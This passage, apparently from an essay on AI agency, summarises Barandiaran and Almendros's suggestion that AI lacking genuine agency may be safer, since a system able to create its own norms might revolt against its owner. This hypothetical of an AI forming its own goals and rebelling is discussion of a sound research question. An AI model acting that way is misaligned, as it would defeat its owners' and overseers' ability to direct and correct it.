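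Barandiaran and Almendros suggest the lack of genuine agency may be a safety feature. A system that could create its own norms might adopt its owner's, but it might also revolt. A company would presumably prefer an agent that completes long tasks and never forms goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether anyone can build such an agent that works well.
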